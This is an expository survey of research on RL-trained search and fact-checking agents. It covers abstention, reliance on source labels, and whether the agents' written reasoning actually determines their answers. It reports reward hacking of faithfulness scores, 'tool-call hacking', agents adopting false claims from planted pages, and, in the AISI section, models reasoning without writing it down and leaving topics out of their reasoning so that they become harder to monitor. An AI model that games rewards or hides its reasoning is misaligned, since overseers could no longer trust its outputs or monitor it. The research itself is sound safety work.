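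AWA-RL's reward depends on the question's past difficulty, not on the documents the agent has found, so abstaining earns the same whether an attempt finds only a planted page or the true article. The agent could still learn to abstain when its evidence is poor, because a guess would usually earn less than abstaining, but it could also learn which questions tend to be hard.

EchoSpec's abstentions partly track difficulty. On ordinary question sets, Search-R1 correctly answered 43.6% of the questions that EchoSpec answered and 22.1% of those it declined. It is less clear how well EchoSpec responds to missing evidence. The Qwen2.5-7B version abstained on 37.6% of questions with the evidence deleted and 27.8% with it intact, and some untrained models showed a gap at least as large. Some of the abstentions with intact evidence were reasonable, because the agent often failed to find the passage.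 The Llama-3.1-8B version did much better, abstaining on 52.5% of questions with the evidence deleted and 25.0% with it intact, though this was a single training run.

The closest evidence of source judgment comes from attempts in which EchoSpec saw planted pages but never reached the true passage. In one test set, the same language model had written both the training pages and the planted pages. The Qwen2.5-7B version abstained in 30.6% of these attempts and deferred in 31.9%. In the other set, where a different model had written the planted pages, it abstained in only 15.2% and deferred in 57.0%. The questions also differed, but Yang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the agent's familiarity with the phrasing of the training pages. Some of its caution therefore seems to depend on a writing style that false pages by another author wouldn't share.

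A direct test would use an unfamiliar question, vary only how believable the single available page is, and measure whether the model's abstention rate changes. EchoSpec's planted pages can't be used for this test because the true and false versions share the same wording. A reader who knows nothing about the subject therefore has no reason to trust one more than the other.

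## Following source labels instead of evidence

Some fact-checking systems give the model a label rating each source's reliability as high or low, often based on ratings from a website such as Media Bias/Fact Check. These labels can distinguish pages that have the same wording but different publishers. However, a model that prefers the high-rated page may be relying on the label without assessing whether the page is credible, a shortcut that fails when the label is wrong.

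Models respond to a source's apparent authority and format even when the content is false or worse than the alternative. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), research agents adopted false claims from high-authority sources 61.0% of the time and from low-authority ones 46.2% of the time. Format had a larger effect. Agents adopted false claims 61.0% of the time when they appeared in papers and 37.5% of the time when they appeared in posts, although anyone can lay out a false claim as a paper. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that searched for items on a user's behalf. When the better item came from a source the model tended to avoid, the model chose an item from a preferred source about two-thirds of the time, even though that item met one fewer requirement. One cause they tested is training that rewards choosing better items, which can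 teach models to judge quality by source.

### The TrustSwap test

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) measures reliance on source labels with a test called TrustSwap. Each of its 1,584 claims comes with several pieces of evidence, each with a text, a web domain and a label of high, medium, low or unknown reliability. The model returns a verdict ("supports", "refutes" or "not enough information"), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a decision on whether to search again. The researchers then swap the high and low labels, leave every text and domain unchanged, and run the model again.

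By their standard, the text should determine a model's verdict, and the source labels should affect only its confidence and its inclination to search. They tested five models in six settings, combining two prompts with three datasets: AVeriTeC (real-world claims), CONFACT (claims whose sources often conflict) and SciFact (scientific claims). The main setting is AVeriTeC with a prompt that explains the labels but gives no advice on using them.

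The model's confidence and its tendency to search each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the swap also changed verdicts. The table counts only cases where the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. A reversal is a change between "supports" and "refutes", and an abstention change is a change to or from "not enough information".

| Model | Verdicts changed, main setting | Reversals | Abstention changes | Verdicts changed, range over six settings |
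|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 4.1–19.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% | 3.8–20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9–15.8% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% | 6.7–22.6% |
| Veri-R1 (3 billion parameters) | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% | 15.8–50.0% |

One claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from the agency's website. The trained 4B model answered "supports" with a confidence of 0.95 when the labels were high. When they were low, it answered "not enough information" with a confidence of 0.3 to 0.5 and asked for another search. The domain ice.gov was visible both times, so a careful reader might have doubted the low label rather than the figures.

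That abstention is defensible, since declining to answer can be the better choice when confidence is low, whatever the reason. Su and colleagues accept that abstaining may be preferable in some systems, so they report reversals separately.

Reversals are harder to defend when the sources agree. Another claim was that mourners had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. The evidence included a notice that the church would admit only 240 people because of distancing, yet the model answered "supports". Raising a Facebook source's label from low to high changed the verdict to "refutes", which was correct. The model's confidence was 0.95 both times. The text already contradicted the claim, so the correct verdict shouldn't have depended on the label.

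For the trained 4B model, 74% of reversals occurred in evidence sets with high-rated sources and no low-rated ones. Su and colleagues argue that weighing evidence by reliability can't explain these reversals, because the swap lowers every high label together. However, such a set can also contain medium-rated sources, whose labels don't change. If a medium-rated source disagreed with a high-rated one, it would have the higher rating after the swap, so some of these reversals could be reasonable.

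A prompt telling the models not to let the source label change their verdict increased verdict changes in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the trained 4B model on AVeriTeC, the rate rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. Most of the changes were abstentions. The same prompt also advised the models to search again instead of committing to a verdict when only low-rated sources were available, so the models were partly following its instructions.

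### Veri-R1

The model with the highest rates came from a method built to make fact-checkers use their evidence. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, used GRPO to train models with 3 billion parameters to search a trusted collection and check claims against it. The reward is:

reward = 2 × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × validity + evidence overlap + format

Validity is 1 if the model cites all the reference passages, 0.5 if it cites more than half of them and 0 otherwise. It is always 1 when the correct verdict is "not enough information", because such claims often have no clear evidence to cite. Evidence overlap is the number of correctly cited passages divided by the number of distinct passages in the model's list and the reference list combined. The format score is 1 if the response follows the required format.

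Suppose a claim has two reference passages. A model that gives the right verdict and cites both passages, plus an unnecessary third, earns a reward of 2 + 0.67 + 1 = 3.67. If it cites only one of the two, it has not found more than half of the reference passages, so it earns 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. This discourages correct guesses made without enough evidence. Training raised Qwen2.5-3B's share of correct verdicts on the FEVEROUS dataset from 49.6% to 61.2%.

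The reward treats the reference passages as true, so it doesn't train the model to doubt a source. The training prompt used by He and colleagues also presents passages without reliability labels, so the model can't have learned from this training data how to react to such labels. Su and colleagues didn't test the untrained version of Veri-R1, so their results don't show whether the training made it more sensitive to labels. They also used their own prompt instead of the one Veri-R1 was trained with, so the rates they measured may differ from those in normal use.

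### Why training increased the effect at 8B

Su and colleagues trained models with GRPO, using a reward that covered the verdict, the cited evidence and the format, with no term for source labels. Training still increased the rate of verdict changes in the 8B model in all six settings, from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main one. In the 4B model, the rate changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 percentage points.

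The training data may be the cause. Among the 311 training claims, every one with a low-rated source had "refutes" as its correct verdict. A model could therefore earn the verdict reward on those claims by answering "refutes" whenever it saw a low label, without reading the evidence.

This explanation doesn't fit the types of changes very well. A model that had learned to associate low labels with "refutes" should reverse more verdicts when labels fall, but reversals in the 8B model dropped from 4.2% to 2.6%. The whole increase came from abstention changes, which doubled, even though no training claim paired a low label with "not enough information".

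A more general shift towards abstaining may have contributed. Su and colleagues resampled the training claims so that "not enough information" was the right verdict for 30% of them. With the original source labels, the 8B model gave this verdict on 16.0% of claims before training and 26.0% after. The trained model may therefore have been nearly undecided between answering and abstaining on more claims, so that a change of label could change its verdict.

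### Training with swapped labels

Su and colleagues address this with trust-swap augmentation, which presents each training claim twice, once with the original source labels and once with the labels swapped. The correct verdict is the same both times. Each version has its own GRPO group of eight attempts, and the reward function is unchanged. Because every claim appears with both sets of labels, the labels no longer predict the verdict, and a model that relies on them loses reward.

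In the 4B model, the method reduced verdict changes in four of the six settings, by 7% to 35% of the original rate. In the main setting the rate fell from 8.9% to 7.8%, with no loss of accuracy and no significant weakening of the confidence and search responses. The method also reduced verdict changes after the removal of all labels, from 7.9% to 6.5%, although the model had not trained on that change.

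The improvement came from fewer abstention changes, while reversals stayed the same. Most of the persistent errors also remained. Of the 29 claims whose verdicts had changed in at least four of five ordinary training runs, 23 still changed in all three runs with the remedy.

At 8B, the remedy produced no detectable gain in any setting. In the main setting, the rate was 14.7% with the remedy and 15.0% without it. The researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter of the 4B value to keep training stable, which may have left too little training for the swapped examples to matter. The result is weak evidence that something other than the correlation between low labels and "refutes" was the main cause of the 8B increase, because removing that correlation should otherwise have helped.

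Even if this training succeeded completely, the model would learn only to ignore source labels when reaching a verdict, not to recognise a reliable source.

### Credibility-aware generation

*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces credibility-aware generation, a method intended to make source labels shape the answer. Each document is marked as high, medium or low in credibility. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and writes an explanation that refers to the labels. A smaller model then learns to imitate about 15,000 of these explanations, much as InstructRAG's model learns to imitate rationales.

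For one test, the researchers collected 480 multiple-choice news questions and had language models write fake articles supporting wrong options. They labelled the fake articles as low credibility and the real ones as high. When three quarters of the articles were fake, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained to use such labels answered 61.3% of the questions correctly. The standard instruction-tuned version scored 31.5% with the same labels and 20.4% without them.

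The training taught the model to use the labels, but the test can't show that it judges credibility. Every label in the test was correct, so a model could find the real article by following the labels, without considering whether the content was believable. The training labels came from a retriever's relevance scores, so they didn't measure truth.

The method is also sensitive to label quality. On the multi-step MuSiQue questions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama version scored 34.0% with labels from the retriever and 62.6% when the researchers labeled exactly the supporting evidence as high.

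Real ratings of news sources help much less. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CONFACT, a set of 611 claims, each with search results that support it and others that contradict it. When models received a description of each source's background along with its text, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 73.2% for Llama 3.1 and from 77.6% to 79.9% for Mistral. Since 486 of the claims are false, a system that rejected every claim would score 79.5%. A measure that weights true and false claims equally also rose by about two points for both models.

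Using the ratings earlier was less effective. Removing low-rated sources made almost no difference, and ranking passages partly by credibility lowered accuracy, because a reliable source doesn't always have the most relevant evidence. According to Ge and colleagues, Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable.

### When a reliable and an unreliable source disagree

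Su and colleagues argue that source labels should not affect the model's verdict, because labels can be wrong, outdated or manipulated, and because the model can express doubt about a source through its confidence and its search decision instead. Pan and colleagues in effect disagree, holding that a model facing contradictory documents should follow the more credible one.

Suppose the claim is that Hearst entered publishing in 1887. One source supports it and is right 90% of the time, while another contradicts it and is right 60% of the time. The two texts are equally detailed, the sources make mistakes independently, and the model has no other information. By the same reasoning as in the earlier Bayesian example, the probability that the claim is true is:

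0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

If the labels are swapped and the model relies on them, the probability falls to 0.14. A model that still answered "supports" and reported this confidence would be endorsing a claim it rates as probably false. Giving the same verdict in both cases makes sense here only if that verdict is "not enough information", but that verdict makes no use of the labels even when they are accurate.

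How useful it is depends on how often the labels identify the better source:

| Labels identify the better source | Claim is true, original labels | Claim is true, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 86% | 14% |
| 70% of the time | 64% | 36% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |

An accurate label should therefore decide the verdict in this case, but a label that an attacker can set freely should have no effect. When all the sources agree, Su and colleagues' standard works better. A single supporting source that is right 60% of the time makes the claim less certain than one that is right 90% of the time, but "supports" is still the more likely verdict. Only 252 of TrustSwap's 1,584 claims have both high- and low-rated sources, so most of the test doesn't involve the kind of conflict on which the two approaches differ.

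Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on almost exactly this conflict. Two sources support opposite answers with equally good evidence. One was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, and the researchers then exchange these records. Taken at face value, the second record is no better than a coin toss, so a model should always choose the first source's answer and switch when the records switch. The last column shows how far the exchange moved the models' choices, in percentage points:

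| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Change in choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

The sources' records are the only relevant difference between them, so a model should take those records into account. Source information changed GPT-6 Sol's verdict every time and never changed Qwen3.8-27B's, which makes GPT-6 Sol the better of the two here. A rule that source information must never change the verdict would rank them the other way round. Ignoring the records also doesn't make a model more attentive to evidence. In a related test, changing the order of the reports moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points.

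A model can be justified in changing its answer even when the new answer is wrong. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent commercial models false answers to questions the models normally got right. The models adopted these answers more often as the stated accuracy of the source rose. Shapira and colleagues argue that such changes should be judged by the support available at the time, since the model can't check which answer is correct. By the same standard, the reversal on the Lewis claim was unjustified even though it produced the right verdict.

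How much a model uses a source's record also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts just before Qwen3.5-27B answered, the effect of swapping the sources' records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4 points. With the same changes, the effect stayed below one point for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

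## Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

When a search agent writes that a page is unreliable and then gives a different answer from the page's, it may not have based its answer on that judgment. It might instead have answered from memory, or preferred another page because that page came first.

Reasoning faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning uses the evidence and determines the answer. Suppose an agent retrieves a planted page about Hearst, which gives the date as 1890, and the true article, which gives it as 1887. If the agent writes that neither page gives a date, its reasoning contradicts the evidence. If it writes that the article is the better source but answers 1890, its reasoning didn't determine its answer. The same is true, though harder to see, if it writes that the article is better and answers 1887 but would have given that answer whatever it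 had written.

An agent can reason faithfully and still judge its evidence poorly. If it reads only the planted page, repeats the page's date in its reasoning and answers 1890, it has used its evidence and followed its reasoning without checking the date against another source.

### Three measures and their scorers

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured faithfulness at three points in a search agent's trajectory. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is the average.

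| Measure | Question | Scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Thought to search | Does the query follow from the reasoning just before it? | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and a smaller model that tests whether one text implies another |
| Information to thought | Does the reasoning after a search use what the search returned? | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
| Thought to answer | Does the last block of reasoning support the answer? | A program that looks for the answer in the block, and the implication model |

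The scoring is less strict than the definitions. By definition, reasoning uses the evidence only if it validly summarises the evidence, combines it or draws a conclusion from it. But the judge is prompted to check only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so reasoning that dismisses a page for a bad reason can pass. The program that checks the answer is even less strict. If an agent writes that the page giving 1890 is unreliable and then answers 1890, the agent passes because its reasoning block contains "1890".

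The scorers agreed more closely on information to thought than on thought to answer. For information to thought, one of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 87% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For thought to answer, the program and the implication model agreed on 75.6% of Search-R1's attempts at Natural Questions, with a kappa of 0.46. The program passed 80.8% of these attempts and the implication model 58.3%. The researchers rely on the program because they found that the implication model often rejects sound reasoning when the answer is very short.

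For thought-to-search, the two scorers agreed on 94.7% of cases, but kappa was only 0.058. Zhou and colleagues say kappa values are this low because nearly every query passes. By the usual formula, though, the pass rates they report would give a kappa of about 0.5, so the 0.058 is hard to interpret.

### Right answers with almost no reasoning

The researchers applied the measures to published agents trained with outcome rewards. The table shows the Claude judge's scores for the first two measures and the program's scores for the thought-to-answer measure. ReSearch was trained much like Search-R1, and DeSA is the two-stage method that rewards retrieval in the first stage and answers in the second. All the models have 7 billion parameters.

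| Agent | Questions | Correct | Thought to search | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Natural Questions | 48.0% | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | Natural Questions | 48.8% | 0.906 | 0.241 | 0.032 |
| ReSearch | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.877 |
| DeSA | Natural Questions | 46.8% | 0.627 | 0.255 | 0.575 |
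| Search-R1 | HotpotQA | 43.3% | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | HotpotQA | 43.6% | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch | HotpotQA | 40.6% | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA | HotpotQA | 42.4% | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

Higher accuracy evidently doesn't mean greater faithfulness. The most accurate agent on each set has by far the lowest thought-to-answer scores. This agent is the version of Search-R1 that Jin and colleagues trained with an extra reward for using the blocks correctly.

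The way this agent writes and searches explains much of the result. Zhou and colleagues read its trajectories and found that after receiving documents, it often went straight to another query, writing only a line such as "I need to find out" followed by the question. It also tended to search until it reached the limit, when the program forced it to answer. In those cases, its last block of reasoning restated what it was looking for and couldn't contain the answer.

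The score of 0.032 therefore shows that the agent didn't write down how it reached its answers, but it doesn't show that the answers lacked a basis in the documents. On at least 45% of the Natural Questions set, the agent gave a correct answer without mentioning it in its last block. Jin and colleagues also trained a model from the same base without search, and it got 29.7% right in total. The agent must therefore have taken many of its answers from the passages without writing anything about them.

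Other trajectories contain reasoning that is wrong rather than missing. In one, Search-R1 had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. It retrieved a passage about Walter Sachs, a banker who became a partner at Goldman Sachs and was the son of Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent wrote that there was no information about her husband or his title, repeated the query and answered "partner". The reasoning was wrong because the passage names her husband. The answer also contradicted the reasoning, and apparently came from the passage's description of her son.

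### A reward for faithful reasoning

VERITAS, the training method that Zhou and colleagues propose, adds two of the measures to Search-R1's reward:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × information to thought + 0.02 × thought to answer

The reward leaves out thought-to-search faithfulness because Search-R1 already scored high on it. A right answer with unfaithful reasoning earns 1, while a wrong answer with perfectly faithful reasoning earns 0.07, so faithfulness matters mostly when two attempts are equally right or equally wrong. Performance got worse when either faithfulness weight was above 0.05.

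Asking Claude to judge every attempt would have been too slow and expensive. Instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 samples from Search-R1's trajectories, and the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on 24,000 of them to imitate the labels. The reward model matched 91% of the 100 hand labels, but those hand-labelled examples also came from Search-R1. It agreed with the Claude judge only 73% of the time on the format-trained agent's answers to Natural Questions, so it may be less reliable once training changes how an agent writes.

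The timing of the information-to-thought reward also affected the results. When the researchers used it from the start of training, the information-to-thought score reached 0.766 but accuracy was 43.3%. When they used only exact match for the first pass through the data and then phased in the extra reward, the score was 0.697 and accuracy was 44.7%. They describe the first approach as hacking the faithfulness reward, meaning that a model can write reasoning that scores well without getting better at the task.

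The averages over the usual seven question sets were:

| Training | Correct | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| With the information-to-thought reward | 44.7% | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| With the thought-to-answer reward | 43.9% | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| With both | 44.5% | 0.693 | 0.870 |

The reported gains of about 14% in information to thought and 7.7% in thought to answer are relative, and correspond to 8.5 and 6.2 points. The reward model used to train the agent also scored its information-to-thought gain, and the same kind of text search was used both to reward thought to answer in training and to measure it afterward. Zhou and colleagues say they avoided circularity by using a different Claude model as judge, but this applies to their tests of existing agents, not to the gains from training.

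The middle rows of the table are better evidence. Rewarding only the information-to-thought score raised the thought-to-answer score from 0.808 to 0.869, although the latter wasn't part of the reward, so the agent wasn't just learning to satisfy each scorer separately. The gains varied by dataset, however. With both rewards, the information-to-thought score rose from 0.762 to 0.929 on Natural Questions but only from 0.349 to 0.356 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

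Neither reward depends on whether the evidence is true. An agent that finds a planted page, repeats its false date of 1890 in the reasoning and gives that date as its answer scores 0 for exact match but can receive the full 0.07 for faithfulness. An agent that recalls the correct date, 1887, and writes nothing about the pages scores 1 for the answer but loses the information-to-thought bonus. Zhou and colleagues added no planted pages, so their results don't show whether agents that reason more faithfully defer more or less to the pages they retrieve.

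### Tool-call hacking and Proof-of-Use

An agent can also earn a high reward for well-formed searches and correct answers even though its reasoning and actions don't depend on what the searches return. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. Saying that an agent does this is a stronger claim than saying it has a low VERITAS score, because dependence is about whether the search results causally affect the agent's reasoning and actions, not about what the agent writes.

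One sign they give is that an agent settles on a single tool. They retrained DeepResearcher, an earlier agent that learns from format and answer rewards, with a wider set of tools. Web search made up 94.6% of its calls, and the web browser, which reads the pages a search finds, made up only 3.2%. Such narrow tool use suggests poor research, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent ignored the search results.

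Their remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, requires the agent to begin each block of reasoning after a search by stating whether the results were helpful ("yes" or "no") and giving the identifiers of any passages it is referring to. The agent receives a reward of +1 if the statements have the right form, the identifiers exist, and it cites at least one passage with a "yes" and none with a "no". Otherwise it receives −1. An agent could satisfy this rule by saying "yes" and citing any passage, so the method also includes a test that changes the evidence.

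The test picks one step in the attempt and reads off the probability that the model assigns to "yes". If the agent said "yes", the program replaces the passages it named with text on another topic, and the probability should fall. If the agent said "no", the program replaces one passage with text that a language model has written to look relevant to the query, and the probability should rise. The reward is the size of the change in the expected direction. With invented probabilities:

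| Agent's statement | Change to the evidence | P(yes) before | P(yes) after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Named passages become off-topic | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.70 |
| Helpful | Named passages become off-topic | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| Not helpful | A passage becomes plausible and relevant | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.50 |

In the middle row, the agent called the results helpful almost regardless of their content, so it earns very little.

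This checks whether the statement responds to the text, which no one could establish by reading the reasoning. But it trains the agent to judge relevance. The inserted text doesn't have to be factual, and the agent's reward increases with how helpful it finds the text. The planted page about Hearst would work well as an insert, and an agent that doubted the page and kept its answer of "not helpful" would get no reward for doing so.

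The last part of the reward combines two scores for the answer, one for how well the cited passages support it, as judged by GPT-4o mini, and one for whether it is correct. The weight on support, α, shrinks as the agent's recent answers improve. If the agent cites only the planted page, the false answer, 1890, receives about α, and the correct answer, 1887, given from memory, receives about 1 − α. The false answer therefore gets the higher reward until α falls below one half later in training.

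Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way, after it had imitated trajectories written by GPT-5. Averaged over seven question sets, a language model graded 67.4% of its answers as correct, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher with the wider set of tools. The gap was smaller by word overlap (F1), at 57.2 against 52.6. Imitation alone reached 41.9% by the model's grading, and reinforcement learning added the other 25.5 points. The advantage over DeepResearcher can't be attributed to any one reward, because the two agents differed in several rewards and in their starting point. Testing two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and the final agent better, which suggests that changing the evidence helped.

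Adding a tool unrelated to the task also lowered the agent's score less than the original DeepResearcher's. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

In the most direct check, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content" and kept the surrounding structure. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. The Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and decided to try another tool. Ma and colleagues report seeing this contrast consistently, but they give only one example and no rate. An empty result is also the easiest kind of bad evidence to notice, because detecting it requires no knowledge of the subject or the source.

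### Changing the evidence instead of reading the reasoning

A judge who reads the reasoning can catch an agent that misreports a page, cites a passage that doesn't exist or contradicts its own conclusion, but can't tell whether the stated reason led to the answer. An agent that weighs two sources can write the same text as one that recalls the answer 1887 and then looks for objections to the page with a different answer. Rationales written by a model that was given the answer, such as InstructRAG's, are examples of the second process.

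Researchers can learn more by changing the documents and running the agent again. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that alters the documents a search agent retrieves rather than the model's internal reasoning, because the documents are observable and a search system controls them. *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) hides the piece of evidence an agent had adopted in each of 77 cases and measures the agent's performance again. It concludes that the evidence contributed to the decisions and wasn't a justification added afterwards.

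An agent's later searches depend on everything before them, so testing the effect of a passage requires good controls. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) replayed an agent's saved tool calls up to a point where the text extracted from a web page had left out passages supporting the answer. One copy of the agent then continued with the extracted text unchanged, while another continued with one of its passages replaced by an omitted supporting passage from the same page. The query, the pages and the number of passages stayed the same. When the extracted text had left out all the supporting passages, the swap raised the success rate by 16.7 percentage points and cut later searches by 64.0%.

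These experiments show that a passage affected what the agent did, but not that the agent judged the passage credible, since a model that treats every document as true would also respond to the swap. A test of whether the agent judges sources has to vary the source separately from the claim.

Suppose an agent writes that it trusts a well-referenced biography, which gives the date as 1887, over a page that gives 1890 and cites no sources. A researcher could swap the two dates and change nothing else. If the agent relies on the references, it should now answer 1890. If it relies on memory, it will still answer 1887, perhaps with a new reason for distrusting the biography. The question would have to be unfamiliar, so that the agent can't answer it from memory.

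Even this doesn't test whether the written reasoning affects the answer, because the references might affect it regardless of what the agent writes about them. To check that, the researcher would have to edit the reasoning, for example by changing "cites nothing" to "is well referenced", and let the agent continue from there. A single unchanged answer would prove little, because the agent may have had another sufficient reason, such as a third page that agrees with the biography. If the answer hardly ever changed over many questions, the remark probably had no effect on it. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research that alters reasoning steps this way, but none of their three measures does so.

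### Reasoning that the strongest models don't write down

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, found in December 2026 that models can do more and more without written reasoning. Its researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

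Recent models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute didn't measure how often models do this without being told. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the results as part of a wider weakening of the properties that make it possible to oversee models. In the full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

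Comparing two pages about Hearst takes far fewer steps than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model that can solve such a problem without writing out its reasoning can probably weigh two sources that way too. AISI's figures come from mathematics, however, and don't measure source judgment. If models can weigh sources this way, a model may have considered a source's reliability even if its written reasoning never mentions it, and may not have needed a sentence calling a page unreliable to reach its answer. For the same reason, counting how often agents write about a source's authority doesn't reliably show how often they consider it or whether writing about it affects their answers. The problem also occurs in smaller models, as the 7-billion-parameter agent with almost empty reasoning blocks shows.

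Ordinary progress in training seems to push models in this direction. An OpenAI team including Pachocki (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better also reason better without writing their reasoning out, and that reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. The team calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

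Training can also strengthen the link between reasoning and answer. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using labels or a second model as a monitor. It made monitoring easier in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models without that problem. Such a reward might lead a search agent to write more plainly that it is relying on the planted page. This would help a reader catch the mistake but would not make the agent less likely to rely on the page.

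## Rewarding the assessment as well as the answer

A process reward is a training score for intermediate steps, such as citing the right passage, and researchers usually add it to the outcome reward. It can help when the outcome reward gives the model nothing to learn from, as when all eight attempts at the Hearst question give the answer 1890. If one attempt also found Hearst's biography, rewarding that step would raise its score above the others, and the model could learn from the group.

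What the model learns then depends on what the process reward measures. Suppose two attempts each retrieve a planted page and the biography. The first calls the planted page an authoritative archive, cites it and answers 1890. The second cites the biography, writes nothing about the quality of either source and answers 1887. Three plausible process rewards treat them differently:

| What earns the process reward | Attempt that answers 1890 | Attempt that answers 1887 |
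|---|---|---|
| Citing the passage that the training data mark as correct | 0 | 1 |
| Retrieving passages that make 1887 more probable | Same as the other attempt | Same as the other attempt |
| Weighing the authority of a source | 1 | 0 |

The first reward scores the right attempt higher, but only because someone marked the biography in advance. The second scores both attempts the same because they retrieved the same pages, and so does EchoSpec's bonus for finding the relevant articles. The third scores the wrong attempt higher unless the scorer also has information about which source to trust. The VERITAS reward and Proof-of-Use score whether the reasoning responds to the retrieved text, so they could give both attempts full marks.

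### Useful text among distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, rewarded models for picking out the helpful part of a cluttered prompt. To measure how much clutter hurts performance, they first built NoisyBench, a benchmark of 2,766 questions from 11 existing test sets covering retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears alone and with each of three kinds of distractor: 100 random documents, 20 random chat histories, and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

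Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, averaged 77.8% without distractors, 70.8% with random documents, 62.5% with random chats and 48.0% with hard negatives. On the multi-step MuSiQue questions, hard negatives cut its score from 87.3% to 37.4%.

Most of these distractors test whether a model can recognize irrelevant text rather than false text. For the reasoning and alignment questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote hard negatives that share the question's theme but have no bearing on the answer. A filter then removed any that changed the correct answer or gave it away. The retrieval sets came with their own hard negatives, some of which may state a wrong answer, but the results don't report these separately from passages that are merely unhelpful. For the Hearst question, a typical hard negative would be a page about how another newspaper owner entered publishing, not the planted page that gives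 1890.

For training, the researchers built a dataset called NoisyInstruct by adding distractors and hints to existing questions. A hint is text that helps with the question without containing the answer. Some examples have a hint, some have a distractor, and some have both or neither. They then compared three ways of training on these data:

- Fine-tuning teaches the model to write out the helpful text and the answer.
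- An outcome reward under GRPO depends on whether a judge model accepts the answer.
- The rationale-aware reward adds a score for the reasoning. The model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful text between two markers, and the judge gives 1 if it matches the reference text and 0 otherwise.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The averages over all 11 sets are harmonic means, which low scores pull down strongly, and the averages over the three retrieval sets are ordinary means.

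| Test sets | Distractors | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Outcome reward | With rationale-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | Random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| All 11 | Random chats | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| All 11 | Hard negatives | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Retrieval | Random documents | 58.2 | 34.2 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Retrieval | Random chats | 54.9 | 32.4 | 48.9 | 57.6 |
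| Retrieval | Hard negatives | 26.5 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |

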